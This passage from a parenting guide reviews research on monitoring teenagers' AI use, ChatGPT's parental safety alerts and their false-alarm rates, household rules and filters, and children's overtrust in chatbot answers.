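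It may not be. Dietvorst, Hiemstra and colleagues surveyed 244 Dutch adolescents three times at three-month intervals for *Adolescent Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Adolescent Secrecy*. With the usual statistical model, they too found that felt intrusion predicted later secrecy. When they separated differences between adolescents from changes within each adolescent, the pattern reversed.

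Adolescents whose parents pry more also tend to keep more secrets (the correlation between adolescents was .65). But when adolescents keep more secrets than is usual for them, they later feel that their parents pry less (coefficients of −.27 and −.39), a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The parents may ask less because they don't know there is anything to ask about.

So teenagers whose parents pry tend to be more secretive, but it isn't clear that the prying causes the secrecy. Dietvorst and colleagues' surveys were also too far apart to detect short-term effects, such as a teenager changing a password the day after an argument. Both studies asked about a general feeling of intrusion, which a child who has agreed to let a parent look at the chats might not have.

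Some teenagers want their parents to monitor them more. *Do Parents Meet Adolescents’ Monitoring Standards?* surveyed 519 adolescents aged 12 to 17. Depending on the area of life, between 5.5% and 25.8% thought their parents should monitor them more, and between 8.5% and 23.8% thought their parents should monitor them less. Those who wanted more monitoring told their parents less and took more risks, so a teenager who says little may want to be asked.

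### How ChatGPT's safety alerts work

OpenAI introduced alerts for parents in September 2025. They are meant to bring an emergency to a parent's attention without opening the rest of the child's chats. OpenAI's *Presentem el control parental* (2025), the Catalan edition of the launch announcement, describes the process:

1. A parent and a teenager link their ChatGPT accounts.
2. Software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm.
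3. When it finds some, a small team of trained people reviews the case.
4. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push notification, unless the parent has opted out.

The parent receives a brief description of the type of concern, with advice on where to find help. OpenAI's current help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, says that parents can't access the conversation and that support staff won't provide a transcript. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which ends the alerts. If the teenager does it, the parent gets a notice.

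In July 2026 OpenAI began alerting parents when it deactivates a linked teenager's account over violent threats or acts of violence. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) presents this as a way to inform parents of something serious while respecting the teenager's privacy. Violent fiction, gaming, talk about the news and general anger are not supposed to trigger the alert. In August the company added alerts about disordered eating. Reviewers check these before they go out, as they do with self-harm alerts, but account deactivations may go through a different process. The disordered eating alerts cover only ordinary chats, not Work or Codex, ChatGPT's tools for longer tasks and programming.

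This arrangement keeps the chat from the parent, but a reviewer at OpenAI may still look at it. Some teenagers on Reddit already worried that a chatbot they used like a therapist was not bound by confidentiality. A parent who links the accounts can at least explain beforehand who might read what, and when.

The alerts may also fail to arrive. In tests for *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the institute suspects that the system gives more weight to an account's history than to the severity of a message. Tech Times' *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports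 that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended the way it links accounts.

Two alerts in 450 prompts is not a detection rate, since one alert can cover a whole conversation and some prompts may not have warranted any. The lack of alerts on new accounts is more worrying. According to OpenAI's help page, it can take up to a few hours after linking before alerts can go out, which might explain part of the problem if the testers began at once. But parents are quite likely to link accounts in the same week they become worried, and the system seems to have worked worst on new accounts.

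### Which conversations deserve an alert

Parents and experts disagree about what should set off an alert. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu and colleagues showed excerpts from young people's Character.AI chats to eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology. Parents often rated a conversation as high risk because of a single event, such as one mention of suicide or one flirtatious exchange. The experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or a growing dependence on the chatbot.

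The parents and experts wanted different alerts as a result. Many parents wanted alerts about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing role-play as well as emergencies, and one asked for a notice about "even the most minor conversation". The experts mostly wanted to involve parents only in a crisis, and otherwise to point the young person towards a helpline or a professional. One expert expected that no young person would willingly use a service that logged every conversation for their parents. Another noted that some parents would overreact or wouldn't know how to help.

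The experts disagreed about what counts as a crisis. One would report any mention of suicide, as a counsellor would. Another would answer a fleeting mention with a hotline number and tell the parents if it came up again. If the Youth AI Safety Institute is right about account history, ChatGPT's alerts are closer to the second approach and will miss a child who says something alarming once and means it.

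The study interviewed few people, so it is better evidence of why the two groups disagree than of how common each view is. Parents and experts did agree that alerts should include context and advice on how to start a conversation, rather than raw transcripts. ChatGPT's alerts come with resources, but the description is so brief that a parent is unlikely to recognise a false alarm.

### Why most alerts could be false

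At launch, OpenAI acknowledged that it might sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger. Its help page gives no rate for false alarms or missed cases, so the numbers in this example are hypothetical.

Suppose 10,000 teenagers have linked accounts and 50 of them are in acute distress. The system detects 80% of those 50 and wrongly raises an alarm for 1% of the other 9,950.

| Hypothetical example | In acute distress | Not in acute distress | Total |
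|---|---|---|---|
| Parent gets an alert | 40 | About 100 | About 140 |
| Parent gets no alert | 10 | About 9,850 | About 9,860 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of about 140 alerts, or 29%, are true, even though the system wrongly flags just 1% of the teenagers who are fine. Those teenagers are so numerous that 1% of them is more than the 80% of distressed teenagers the system correctly flags. This is called the base-rate problem, and it affects any search for something rare.

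Human review can reduce false alerts. If reviewers checked the software's 140 suspected cases before alerting parents, and dismissed nine in ten of the false ones but also wrongly dismissed one in ten of the true ones, parents would get 36 true alerts and 10 false ones. Then 78% of alerts would be true, but the system would miss 14 teenagers instead of 10.

The broader alerts that many parents want would find more children in distress but also raise more false alarms. If a more sensitive system caught 95% of the teenagers in distress but also raised alarms for 5% of the rest, parents would receive about 48 true alerts and about 500 false ones. That might be acceptable for finding eight more children, if the parents answered every alert calmly. But after a third false alarm, a parent may stop paying attention, and the child may unlink the account.

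### What to do with an alert

In the first version of the example, an alert raises the chance that a child is in acute distress from 1 in 200 to about 2 in 7. That justifies talking to the child straight away, but not treating the alert as a diagnosis.

OpenAI advises parents to ask about the teenager's immediate safety, listen without judgment, and help them contact someone they trust, a professional or a crisis helpline. If there may be immediate danger, the parent should call emergency services rather than wait for an explanation. Otherwise, the parent could begin by saying that they received a message, that it may be a mistake, and that they'd like to know how the teenager is doing.

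Punishing the child or taking the phone away is a poor first step, because the parent has no transcript and depends on what the child is willing to tell them. A child who says the conversation was for a story may well be telling the truth, but they may also be frightened, so it's worth asking again in a day or two even if the first answer was reassuring. An alert about eating is a good reason to see a doctor if the child's meals or weight have also changed. If OpenAI has deactivated the account over violence, the parent can ask the child what they wrote and contact the company if the decision looks wrong.

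The absence of an alert deserves less weight than an alert. In the example, 10 of the roughly 9,860 teenagers without an alert are in acute distress, about 1 in 1,000. If the system detected only a tenth of cases, the figure would be about 1 in 220, barely lower than the initial 1 in 200. A parent who is worried about a child's mood should ask the child about it, with or without an alert.

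## Setting limits and loosening them with age

Parents who find out what their child does with an assistant may want to stop some of it. They can forbid the assistant entirely, or limit how long the child uses it, what the child uses it for, or which features are switched on.

| Limit | Example | What it can prevent | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | No companion apps on the child's phone | Every conversation with that product on that phone | The same product on a friend's phone |
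| Time | No chatbot after nine in the evening | Long sessions and late-night conversations | A harmful reply in the first minute |
| Purpose | Help with schoolwork, but no role-play | Uses the child knows are off limits and agrees to avoid | Secret use, and conversations that drift |
| Features | No image-making or voice mode | Whatever needs that feature | Anything the child can type |

An AI assistant composes each reply during the conversation, so parents can rule out a bad reply in advance only by limiting access. Such a limit also blocks good replies, and it applies only to devices the parent controls.

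A time limit applies to every conversation, regardless of content. Ten minutes is long enough for an explanation of fractions or a sexual role-play. But a time limit can keep a tired child from being alone with a chatbot at midnight.

Purpose limits, such as "only for school", come closest to what most parents want, but they depend on the child noticing when the purpose has changed. A 13-year-old who asks for help with *Romeo and Juliet* may ask the assistant to play Romeo, and twenty messages later the homework has turned into flirting without the child deciding to break a rule. It probably helps if parents say in advance what to do when this happens, such as closing the chat and starting a new one. Parents also tend to think of AI as a tool for learning and overlook its other uses, according to research that Berkane and colleagues cite, so a parent who sets a school-only rule may not have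 thought about what else the child would do with it.

Some parents of young children limit features by choosing a simpler device. A parent interviewed for *A Process Framework of Family AI Use in Early Education and Care* preferred a smart speaker without a screen, which the child asked about the weather or told to sing a song. This reduces screen time, but a speaker can give a wrong answer as easily as a phone can.

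Parents can enforce any of these limits themselves or with software, a distinction that *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* takes from earlier internet research. Software is best suited to limits on time and access, because it can enforce them without analyzing the conversation.

### How a limit backfires

In the television studies, children whose parents restricted viewing had very slightly better outcomes on average. But some children respond to a rule by wanting the forbidden thing more. Psychologists attribute this to reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that one feels has been taken away, which a teenager can do by breaking the rule. Meeus, Beyens and colleagues (2018), in *Managing positive and negative media effects among adolescents*, add that teenagers are more likely to see a rule as illegitimate when their parents know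 less about the medium than they do. Many parents know less about chatbots than their teenagers do.

Amy Nathanson studied parental limits on television in 2002. According to Ohio State University's *Restricting TV Viewing At Home* (2003), 159 college students answered questions about their high school years, and 138 of their parents, mostly mothers, described how they had controlled the students' viewing. Students whose parents had restricted violent or sexual programmes felt less warmly toward their parents and reported watching more of those programmes with friends.

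This could be a boomerang effect, but it is unclear which came first. Parents may have set the rules because their teenager was already watching such programmes at a friend's house, and students who were annoyed with their parents may have remembered more rules.

*Restrictive mediation and unintended effects* (White, Rasmussen and King, 2015) surveyed 483 undergraduates to examine whether reactance accounted for the links between restriction and three unwanted outcomes: a worse attitude toward parents, a greater liking for the restricted content, and more viewing of it with friends.

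Reactance accounted for the whole link between restriction and both liking the content and watching it with friends, but only part of the link between restriction and attitudes toward parents. If these links are causal, a parent who can set a rule without provoking reactance won't make the content more attractive, though the child may still resent the parent a little. The survey can't establish causation, because the students reported everything at once and from memory.

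Children can get around a ban on chatbots more easily than they could a ban on a television programme, because they can use any friend's phone. A child who isn't supposed to be using a chatbot will also find it hard to tell a parent about a frightening reply.

### Three ways to impose the same rule

Patti Valkenburg and colleagues suspected that studies of restriction had conflicting results because researchers had counted rules without asking how parents presented them. *Developing and validating the Perceived Parental Media Mediation Scale* (2013) describes the questionnaire they built, which asks adolescents how often their parents restrict or discuss media and in what style. It distinguishes three styles of restriction.

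| Style of restriction | What the parent does | What the adolescent would agree with |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy-supportive | Gives a reason and takes the child's view seriously | My parents would explain why it's better not to watch |
| Controlling | Uses anger, pressure or punishment | My parents would get angry if I still wanted to watch |
| Inconsistent | Forbids something and later allows it | They say no, but I know I'll be able to watch after a while |

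Valkenburg's team tested the questions on 761 children aged 10 to 14, then surveyed 499 adolescents again and found that their answers were stable. CcaM, the Amsterdam research centre where Valkenburg worked, reports that families in which parents explained their restrictions had less conflict and more helpful children.

A parent can be inconsistent without being harsh or unreasonable. Giving in brings peace for the evening, but it teaches the child that asking again works, so the child asks more persistently next time.

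Fikkers, Piotrowski and Valkenburg (2017) used the questionnaire in *A matter of style?* to study violent television and games. They surveyed 1,029 Dutch adolescents aged 10 to 14, nearly all in sibling pairs, and 942 of them again a year later. The adolescents reported how many hours a week they spent on violent programmes and games, and how often they hit, kicked, threatened or swore at others when angry. The table gives the correlations with each style.

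| Style of restriction | Violent media, first year | Aggression, first year | Change in violent media a year later | Change in aggression a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy-supportive | −.32 | −.17 | +.04 | −.01 |
| Controlling | .00 | +.15 | .00 | −.07 |
| Inconsistent | +.26 | +.22 | +.01 | −.03 |

The first-year correlations are much larger than the −.06 that Collier and colleagues found for restriction overall, except for the zero correlation between controlling restriction and violent media. That average may therefore have combined parents who explained with parents who gave in. Boys reported fewer explanations and more violent media, but the first-year links between style and violent media remained when the team controlled for sex.

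A year later, no style predicted a change in violent viewing. The only significant figure in the last two columns is the −.07 for controlling restriction, which was associated with a very small fall in aggression, the opposite of what the team had expected.

Fikkers and colleagues suggest that a one-year interval was too long, because parents and adolescents may renegotiate their rules every few months. The child may also shape the parent's style. A parent can easily be reasonable about violent games with a child who has little interest in them, but almost any parent will eventually give inconsistent answers to a child who asks every evening.

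Parents may also misjudge their own style. When *Parental Media Mediation in Adolescence* (2019) compared parents' and adolescents' accounts, parents reported more autonomy-supportive mediation than their adolescents did. A parent could check by asking the child what a rule is for. If the child puts it down to the parent's dislike of phones, that would suggest the explanation hadn't got through. The same parent may also explain a rule at one time and shout about it at another. In the Dutch survey, adolescents whose parents explained more also reported slightly more anger and punishment (r = +.14).

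### Where a firm limit makes sense

A parent can be firm without being controlling, for instance by calmly explaining a rule while refusing to bargain over it. Refusing to bargain seems right in at least three cases.

Setting limits is easiest with young children. An 8-year-old can't be expected to notice that a conversation has drifted, and is less likely to feel that a rule is an attack on their independence. Young children also need to know what they may do, so it is probably worth telling them "You can ask it about dinosaurs" along with the prohibitions. Piotrowski studied Dutch children aged 3 to 8 and found that the style of mediation was related to media use even at that age. The largest associations were with encouragement. Children whose parents actively encouraged educational content used more of it and watched less violence.

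Sexual and romantic role-play is another case for restriction. The best support comes from Meeus and colleagues, who surveyed 475 Flemish adolescents aged 12 to 18 about antisocial media content and their own antisocial behaviour. Adolescents whose parents restricted media and explained why saw less of this content and behaved less antisocially. Respectful discussion did not weaken the link between seeing the content and behaving antisocially, though it strengthened the link between seeing helpful characters on screen and behaving helpfully. The researchers concluded that antisocial content may call for more restriction.

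That was a single survey, and antisocial television is only a rough analogy for a chatbot that responds to a child's flirting. But parents don't need much evidence of harm to rule out sexual role-play with a machine, because a child loses very little by missing it. The most practical approach is an access limit on companion apps and a purpose rule for general assistants, which can do the same role-play if asked.

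The hardest case is a distressed child who turns to an AI companion. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* notes that adolescents may tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts, that few regulations cover how companies offer these products, and that families' safety concerns have already reached the courts. At least one other person should know when a child is in danger.

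A ban alone on such conversations could make that more likely, because a child who breaks it has a reason to hide the conversation. The firm part of the rule should be that the child tells someone: "If you ever think about hurting yourself, you tell me, your aunt or a helpline, whatever you've said to the app. You won't lose your phone for it." If the child already relies on a companion app every night, it is probably safer to find a person the child will talk to before removing the app. None of the studies here tested either piece of advice.

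### How well filters work

Filters are the oldest attempt to enforce content limits with software. They fail by underblocking, which lets harmful material through, and by overblocking, which keeps out material the child has good reason to see. Przybylski and Nash (2018), in *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material*, point out that overblocking most harms young people who have nobody to ask offline, such as gay and transgender teenagers looking for information about health and relationships.

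In two surveys, parents said whether they used a filter, and adolescents privately reported whether they had seen sexual material online. The first, from 2010, covered 13,176 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 16 across Europe. Of the adolescents without a filter, 23% had seen such material in the past year, compared with 16% of those with one.

Przybylski and Nash used such gaps in risk to calculate how many households would have to install a filter to protect one additional child. If the risk falls from 23% to 16%, filters protect about 7 children in 100, so about 15 households must filter for each child protected (100 divided by 7, with rounding). The number varied by type of material, from 17 for nudity to 77 for violent pornography. They had decided that if the number was above 10, the effect was too weak to matter in practice.

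Even 15 is probably too favourable, because younger children in the survey were more likely to have a filter and, for reasons unrelated to filters, less likely to have seen sexual material. At age 11, 29% had a filter and 8% had seen such material, while at 16 the figures were 15% and 35%. If filters did nothing and the survey had equal numbers of children at each age, these differences alone would produce about 3 points of the 7-point gap.

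The second survey, which was British, avoids most of this problem because all 1,004 adolescents were 14 or 15. Przybylski and Nash registered their analysis before collecting the data. About 39% of the adolescents had seen sexual material in the past six months, whether or not their parents used a filter. More of them had seen violent pornography in homes with filters (14%) than in homes without (7%).

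Some parents probably installed a filter after finding that their child had seen violent pornography, since it's hard to see how a filter could lead a child to it. *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?*, a review of 40 studies, reports that the use of parental controls depends on the ages of parents and children, their digital skills and the parents' wish to reduce online risk. Families with filters therefore differ from other families to begin with, so these surveys could miss a modest benefit. Przybylski and Nash call for randomised trials.

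These filters were for websites. Software that screens an assistant's replies works differently and may do better, but it has to avoid the same two errors. For example, a setting that blocked all talk of sex would also block a 12-year-old's question about periods.

### How limits change with age

Parents loosen their rules quickly in the early teens. *Longitudinal patterns of digital parenting restrictions and adolescent screen use* (Lopez, Lopez-Flores and colleagues, 2026) followed 8,089 US adolescents over three yearly visits and grouped their families by how much the parents restricted screens.

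| Level of restriction | About age 13 | About age 14 | About age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 47% | 35% | 25% |
| Moderate | 39% | 40% | 39% |
| Low | 14% | 25% | 36% |

Only 0.1% of parents moved the other way, keeping restriction low for two years and then making it high. The visits took place between 2019 and 2024, so the end of pandemic restrictions may account for some of the loosening.

Adolescents with highly restrictive parents reported 56 fewer minutes of screen time a day than those with the least restrictive parents. Software on a smaller group's Android phones recorded a difference of 79 minutes, so dishonest reporting doesn't explain the gap. In the adolescents' own reports, the gap shrank by about 13 minutes with each year of age. The phone records showed no clear decrease with age, but fewer than 1,000 adolescents a year provided them, too few to rule one out. Lopez and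 colleagues acknowledge that parents may also restrict less because their child already uses screens little.

The strongest predictors of screen time were having a screen playing in the room as the child falls asleep and the child falling asleep while using one. Both partly measure screen use itself, since a child who falls asleep holding a phone has been using it. Lopez and colleagues cite an experiment that gives better evidence for a bedtime rule. Adolescents who switched off their phones for the hour before bed slept 21 minutes longer, though many of those invited refused to take part. Charging the phone outside the bedroom is a good choice for a family that wants only one time limit on an assistant.

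Less screen time doesn't necessarily mean fewer problems. *Parental Internet-Specific Rules and the Onset of Adolescents’ Problematic Social Media Use* (Geurts, 2025) followed 315 Dutch adolescents aged 9 to 19 to see whether rules prevent problems from starting. At the outset, each had at most one symptom of problematic social media use, such as thinking about nothing else or being unable to stop. They answered eight questions about rules, on topics such as long sessions and phones at dinner or in the bedroom. Over the next 18 months, about a third of those who stayed in the study developed two or more symptoms.

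Rules made no difference on average, but the average concealed a change with age:

- Below about 12.3 years, adolescents with stricter rules were less likely to develop symptoms. At 12.3, rules one standard deviation stricter went with about 43% lower odds.
- Between 12.3 and 15.7, rules showed no reliable effect.
- Above 15.7, adolescents with stricter rules were more likely to develop symptoms. At 15.7, the same difference in rules went with about 81% higher odds.

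The result fits the earlier study by Geurts and colleagues, in which rules had no effect on later symptoms. The adolescents in that study were 13 on average, within the age range where the newer study also found no effect.

The ages 12.3 and 15.7 are poor cutoffs for a child's rules, though, because they only mark where the effect was distinguishable from zero in this small sample, and a larger sample would give different ages. The estimated effect changes gradually and crosses zero at about 14. Strict rules were also rare among the older adolescents, so the few parents who kept them may have had a particular reason to worry. In addition, 38% of the sample dropped out before the outcome could be measured.

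More surprisingly, involving children in setting the rules made no difference. This counts against the idea that a rule's success depends on the parents' style. *Family-school autonomy support for children's responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* repeats that idea when it attributes the effect of mediation to the reason a parent gives rather than to the amount of restriction. However, Geurts measured involvement by asking parents a single question, and parents tend to overrate themselves. The study also had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a small effect. A large benefit from involving the child still looks unlikely, at least for this outcome, and the way parents enforce a rule may matter more than how they set it.

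If AI assistants are like social media in this respect, it makes sense for parents to set clear limits before about age 12, expect those limits to be less effective after that, and have few left by 16. This may not apply to firm limits on sexual role-play, or to the homework rule below, which protects a child's practice rather than their time.

### One homework rule, in three styles and at three ages

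A rule that the assistant may not produce finished homework limits what a child may use it for. The child may ask it to explain long division but may not hand in a solution it wrote. Software can only partly enforce this rule, so its success depends heavily on whether the child accepts it.

| Style | How the rule sounds |
|---|---|
| Autonomy-supportive | "Ask it to explain things if you're stuck, but the work you hand in has to be yours. You won't have it in the test, and you only get better at the parts you do yourself. Is there any homework where that seems unfair?" |
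| Controlling | "If I catch you using that thing for homework again, your phone's gone for a week." |
| Inconsistent | "No chatbot for homework." Then, on Thursday at ten, with an essay due: "Fine, just this once." |

The explanation is at least true. In the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse once it was taken away than students who had never had it. The parent also has to mean the question at the end. If the child says that copying out vocabulary teaches nothing, the parent might agree and let the assistant make flashcards, or might disagree and say why.

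In the US study, 70% of parents said they take away screen time for bad behaviour. Taking away a phone for misusing an AI assistant would teach the child to avoid being caught, which is easy with homework.

Reasonable parents are probably most at risk of enforcing limits inconsistently, because homework has deadlines. It helps to decide beforehand what happens if an essay is still unfinished at ten o'clock the night before it is due. The child could hand in what they have with a note to the teacher, so the parent doesn't have to choose between keeping the rule and getting the essay finished.

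The wording should change as the child grows up, and each version should say what the child has to do to move beyond it.

| Age | The rule | When to loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | "You try the homework first. If you're stuck, we'll ask the assistant together, and then you write the answer yourself." | For a month, the child has tried first without a reminder and can explain the help in their own words. They may then ask the assistant alone, in the same room as a parent. |
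| 12 | "Try first. Then you can ask for a hint, an explanation or another example, but not for the answer or for text to hand in." | For half a term, the child can redo one problem a week, chosen by the parent, without the assistant. The weekly check then stops, and the child may also use the assistant to check finished work. |
| 16 | "You decide how to use it, within your school's rules, as long as you could do the work without it." | For a term, test marks are about as good as homework marks. The parent then drops the rule, and only the school's remains. |

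These conditions depend on what the child can do without the assistant, because correct homework is no longer evidence of that. They also give the child a way to regain a freedom without breaking the rule, which should reduce reactance, although none of these studies tested such conditions.

The ages are only starting points. A careful 11-year-old may be ready for the freedom given to a 12-year-old, and a child who struggles to begin assignments may need a hint before the first attempt. A 16-year-old who has never had a rule about AI should start with the rule for 16-year-olds, because strict new rules at that age are the most likely to backfire.

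Parents rarely tighten a rule once they have relaxed it, so when they relax one, they should say what would bring it back. For example, if a 12-year-old fails the weekly problem twice in a row, the parent and child could first check whether the problem was too hard. If it wasn't, they could go back to asking the assistant together for two weeks, and the child would keep the phone.

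## Talking with a child about an assistant's answers

A homework rule settles which answers a child may ask for, but the child still has to decide what to make of them. Parents can help with that through active mediation. In *A different(ial) perspective*, Fikkers (2016) uses violent television to explain that limits work, if they work at all, by reducing what a child sees, while talk works by changing what the child takes away from it. So a parent can't judge talk by how much the child uses the assistant, because after a good conversation the child may use ChatGPT just as often but believe it more selectively.

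A parent's comments can be factual, describing how something works or how it differs from real life, or evaluative, judging it. "Those punches are fake" is a factual comment about a fight on television, and "Hitting people isn't cool" is an evaluative one. A parent talking about an assistant might make a factual comment such as "It learned to write from a huge amount of text, and some of that text was wrong" or an evaluative one such as "That's a weak answer, because it gives no reasons." A parent can also turn either kind of comment into a question, such as "How would it know that?"

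Amy Nathanson's encyclopedia entry, *Parental Mediation of Media Effects*, counts a parent's praise for a programme as active mediation. By that definition, a parent who tells a child "Ask ChatGPT, it knows everything" is also practising active mediation.

### Experiments with adults' comments

Experiments are better evidence of cause than surveys because the researchers decide which children hear a comment. In *Reducing the aggression-promoting effect of violent cartoons by increasing children's fictional involvement*, Nathanson and Cantor (2000) studied 351 children in second to sixth grade, aged roughly 7 to 12. They encouraged children to engage with a violent cartoon from the victim's side. According to Fikkers, this reduced aggression only among boys.

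Nathanson and Yang (2003) tried both statements and questions. According to Ohio State University, 103 children aged 5 to 12 watched five minutes of a children's programme in which three superheroes fought their enemies for a good cause. The programme paused four times for ten seconds while a researcher commented on the violence. One statement was that people in real life don't act like the people in the programme. The children filled in a questionnaire immediately afterwards.

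Younger children who heard statements liked the programme less, but older children liked it more, the opposite of what the researchers intended. When the researchers asked older children questions instead, the children liked the programme slightly less. Nathanson thinks older children find negative statements condescending. That is plausible, but dividing 103 children by age and type of comment leaves small groups, and a researcher's remark may annoy a child more or less than a parent's would.

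The timing of a comment also seems to matter more for older children. In *Proactive vs. Retroactive Mediation*, an experiment with 150 children, those aged 5 to 7 did better with negative comments at any time than with none. Those aged 10 to 12 responded better to comments made before a violent programme than after it, and some reacted against comments made afterwards. With an assistant, this would favour a parent asking "How will you know if it's right?" before the child types the question, because criticism may come too late once the child has enjoyed the answer.

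Comments have been less successful at changing behaviour. Nathanson (2004) compared factual and evaluative comments about violent television. Fikkers lists it among the experiments in which comments changed how children saw the violence, but the children who heard comments were no less aggressive than the others. Grusec (1973) found that comments reduced aggression among 10-year-olds but not 5-year-olds. Hicks (1968) found a reduction only while the adult who had commented was watching, so the children may have held back only because the adult was there. Similarly, a child who checks an assistant's answers when a parent is present may not check them when alone.

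*Counteracting the effects of female stereotypes on television via active mediation* (2002) reports a similarly mixed result from an experiment with 83 children from kindergarten to sixth grade. The adults' comments lowered children's opinions of stereotyped characters, but reduced agreement with the gender stereotypes themselves only among the younger children.

Overall, the experiments changed children's opinions of what was on the screen more reliably than they changed anything else. That is mildly encouraging for talk about assistants, since believing or doubting an answer is such an opinion, but it doesn't show that a few remarks will make a child check answers a month later. Fikkers also looked at talk in the survey of Dutch adolescents that had linked styles of restriction with violent viewing. Neither respectful nor controlling talk changed the link between violent media and aggression.

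### Scepticism about news and advertising

The closest older evidence on children's critical judgment comes from surveys about news and advertising. Erica Austin (1993) found that children whose parents talked with them about television were more sceptical of television news. In a later survey, Austin and colleagues (2000) found that children were less critical of television when their parents said positive things about it.

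How a family talks about other things may matter too. *Mapping Parental Mediation and Making Connections with Media Literacy* (Mendoza, 2007) describes a study by Fujioka and Austin (2002) in which families who encourage children to voice their own opinions discussed television more, while parents who put obedience and harmony first tended to reinforce its messages. Buijzen and Valkenburg (2005) made a similar comparison for advertising, with children aged 8 to 12 and their parents. They found that discussion in families open to the child's opinion was more likely to reduce the effects of advertising than restriction was.

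These were surveys, so the children may have influenced the parents. A sceptical 11-year-old starts a lot of conversations about advertisements.

A bigger problem with applying these findings to assistants is that their answers about schoolwork are mostly right, so a child who distrusts all of them does as badly as Ben did. Distrusting every advertisement works quite well because advertisements are always meant to sell something. Parents who talk about an assistant as they would about an advertisement are therefore teaching the wrong habit, even if they are right to mention that a company wants the child as a customer.

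Drawing a child's attention to something can also strengthen its influence. Nathanson and Botta (2003) asked college students and their parents to recall what the parents had said about television during the high school years. Students whose parents had talked about incidental details, such as thin bodies, tended to have a worse body image, while those whose parents had talked about the plot and characters tended to have a better one. Parents may have commented on incidental details because their child was already unhappy. Still, a parent who constantly talks about how convincing AI sounds might make a child more impressed by it.

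### What children get wrong about assistants

The most obvious mistake a child can make is to think an assistant is always right. In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed 26 middle school girls screenshots of five ChatGPT answers, three of them wrong, and asked whether each was correct. The girls judged the wrong answers to be correct 59% of the time.

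| Wrong answer | Girls who called it correct |
|---|---|
| The product of two five-digit numbers, with the working shown | 51% |
| A list of research papers with authors and dates | 55% |
| Four numbered steps for adding a line break to a comment | 73% |

The girls often judged answers by their appearance. One trusted the numbered list because it labelled the steps, and another trusted the multiplication because ChatGPT had gone through the normal process. Solyst and colleagues call these influences aesthetic legitimacy and perceived transparency. Seeing the steps also helped some girls find the mistake. In one of the two groups, a few thought the steps looked odd and did the multiplication themselves, and others followed their example. Only 36% of that group accepted the wrong product, compared with 67% of the other group, where hardly anyone did the calculation.

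The study is small and already dated. Only ten of the girls had heard of ChatGPT, which would be unusual in a middle school now. By June 2025, middle schoolers in research reported by Klein (2025) in *Inside Middle Schoolers' Take on AI* knew well that AI gets facts wrong.

But a child who knows that assistants make mistakes can still miss a particular one. Dangol, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AI just keeps guessing*, recount a case in which eighth graders researching prophets copied down an AI-generated claim that Moses got chocolate stains out of T-shirts. They also cite research in which children caught errors about subjects they knew well, such as Pokémon or Star Wars, and another study which found that children trusted AI too much on unfamiliar subjects. A parent can use a mistake the child has caught, about football for example, to explain why the assistant might also be wrong about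 the Tudors.

Children also tend to view AI favourably before anyone discusses it with them. In *Children's Mental Models of Generative Visual and Text Based AI Models* (Kosoy, Jeong and Gopnik, 2024), 5- to 12-year-olds had to choose between positive and negative adjectives for AI, and they strongly favoured the positive ones.

Another mistake is to think that an assistant simply looks things up. The girls in the workshop compared ChatGPT to Google, to "an advanced Alexa" and to a calculator, which is why the wrong multiplication shocked them. This belief is harder to correct now that many assistants can search the web. But they can also answer without searching, and an answer with links can still misreport the linked pages. It is therefore better to ask a child "Did it find that somewhere, and does the page agree?" than to say "It doesn't look anything up."

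Children also have different ideas of how AI reasons. *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (2025) found three: that it follows rules, that it generalises from examples, and that it is simply able to reason. The last idea does not help a child understand where mistakes might come from. Information about sources may be the most useful kind of factual comment. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work with voice assistants in which children's trust changed most when they learned where the assistant got its information.

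Children may also take an assistant's friendliness as a sign that it likes them. In focus groups with 24 middle schoolers, Belghith, Mahdavi Goloujeh and colleagues (2024, *Testing, Socializing, Exploring*) found that some used ChatGPT mainly to socialise, while others tested it or explored a subject. Jayathilake and Ma (2026, *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*) reviewed 35 studies and found that a human-like persona, supportive conversation and help that adapts to the child all encourage children to treat chatbots as human. They call children's conflicting ideas about what a chatbot is "dual consciousness". For example, a child can know that a chatbot is a machine and still not want to hurt its feelings.

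Correcting a child's belief that an assistant is human won't necessarily reduce overtrust. According to research that Ozturk and colleagues cite, older children are less inclined to see machines as human but more inclined to trust the information they give. For example, a 14-year-old who rejects the idea that ChatGPT has feelings may still copy its answers.

### Lessons that measured trust or checking

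Researchers have begun testing lessons meant to correct these mistakes. After Solyst and colleagues revealed the right answers and discussed them with the girls, the girls became quicker to name risks. One asked why anyone should trust ChatGPT with medical questions if it couldn't do multiplication. Soon afterwards, girls in the longer of the two workshops still suggested that AI could help cure cancer. The researchers didn't test whether the girls got better at spotting mistakes.

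Dangol and colleagues let 21 children aged 6 to 11 compete with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on puzzles made of coloured squares. One group was sure GPT-4o would solve an easy puzzle, and 6-year-old Mara explained that "AI kind of knows everything". When it failed, the group burst out laughing. Even children who couldn't yet read fluently spotted the errors by comparing the two grids. After watching it fail nine times, a girl called Hana predicted it would solve the tenth puzzle faster but incorrectly.

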